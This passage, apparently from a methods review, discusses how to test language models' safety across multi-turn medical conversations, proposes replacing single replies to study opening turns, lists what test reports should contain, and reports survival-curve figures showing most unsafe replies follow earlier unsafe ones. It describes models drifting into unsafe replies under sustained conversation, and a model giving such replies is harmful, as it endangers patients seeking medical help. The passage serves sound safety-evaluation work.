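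The exceptions include *DailySafe*'s edited messages, Jordan's comparison of earlier refusals, and Kwok and colleagues' matched histories. None of these studies both varied only the quality of the model's first reply and tracked a safety outcome over many turns.

Researchers could fill this gap by adapting Turn Surgery, the method of replacing one reply in a finished conversation. They could replace the first reply in the abscess conversation with one of three safe ones: a flat refusal, an explanation of why the infection is dangerous, or a question about whether the patient can reach an emergency dentist. They could then test the same three as the fifth reply in a longer conversation. This would not show how users react to the new replies, but it would need no patients and put nobody at risk.

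### What a test report should contain

A reader can judge how much a test says about opening and later turns only if the report includes:

- the unsafe rate at every turn, with the number of conversations that reached it and the reasons why others ended
- the source of any conversation lengths used to estimate harm to real users, and whether those users resemble the ones in the test
- the severity weights, if there are any, and the result without them
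- how the researchers produced the user's messages, and whether the user could change his mind or leave
- results for the same final request without the history, and for a harmless version of the conversation
- the effect of changing the opening, next to the effect of an equivalent change later
- the judge's agreement with human experts at each turn, and the main results under a second judge
- the exact model version, system prompt and memory settings.

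A report should also separate first failures from repeated ones. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does this with a survival curve, borrowed from medical research, which shows how many conversations are still free of unsafe replies after each turn. The curve can include conversations that stayed safe until the test ended without assuming they would have stayed safe forever.

In *TAF-MED*, 74% of conversations were still free of unsafe replies after the first turn, about 34% after the second and 28% after the third. Most of the new failures therefore came at the second turn. More than half of the third replies were unsafe, but nearly nine in ten of those came in conversations that already contained an unsafe reply.
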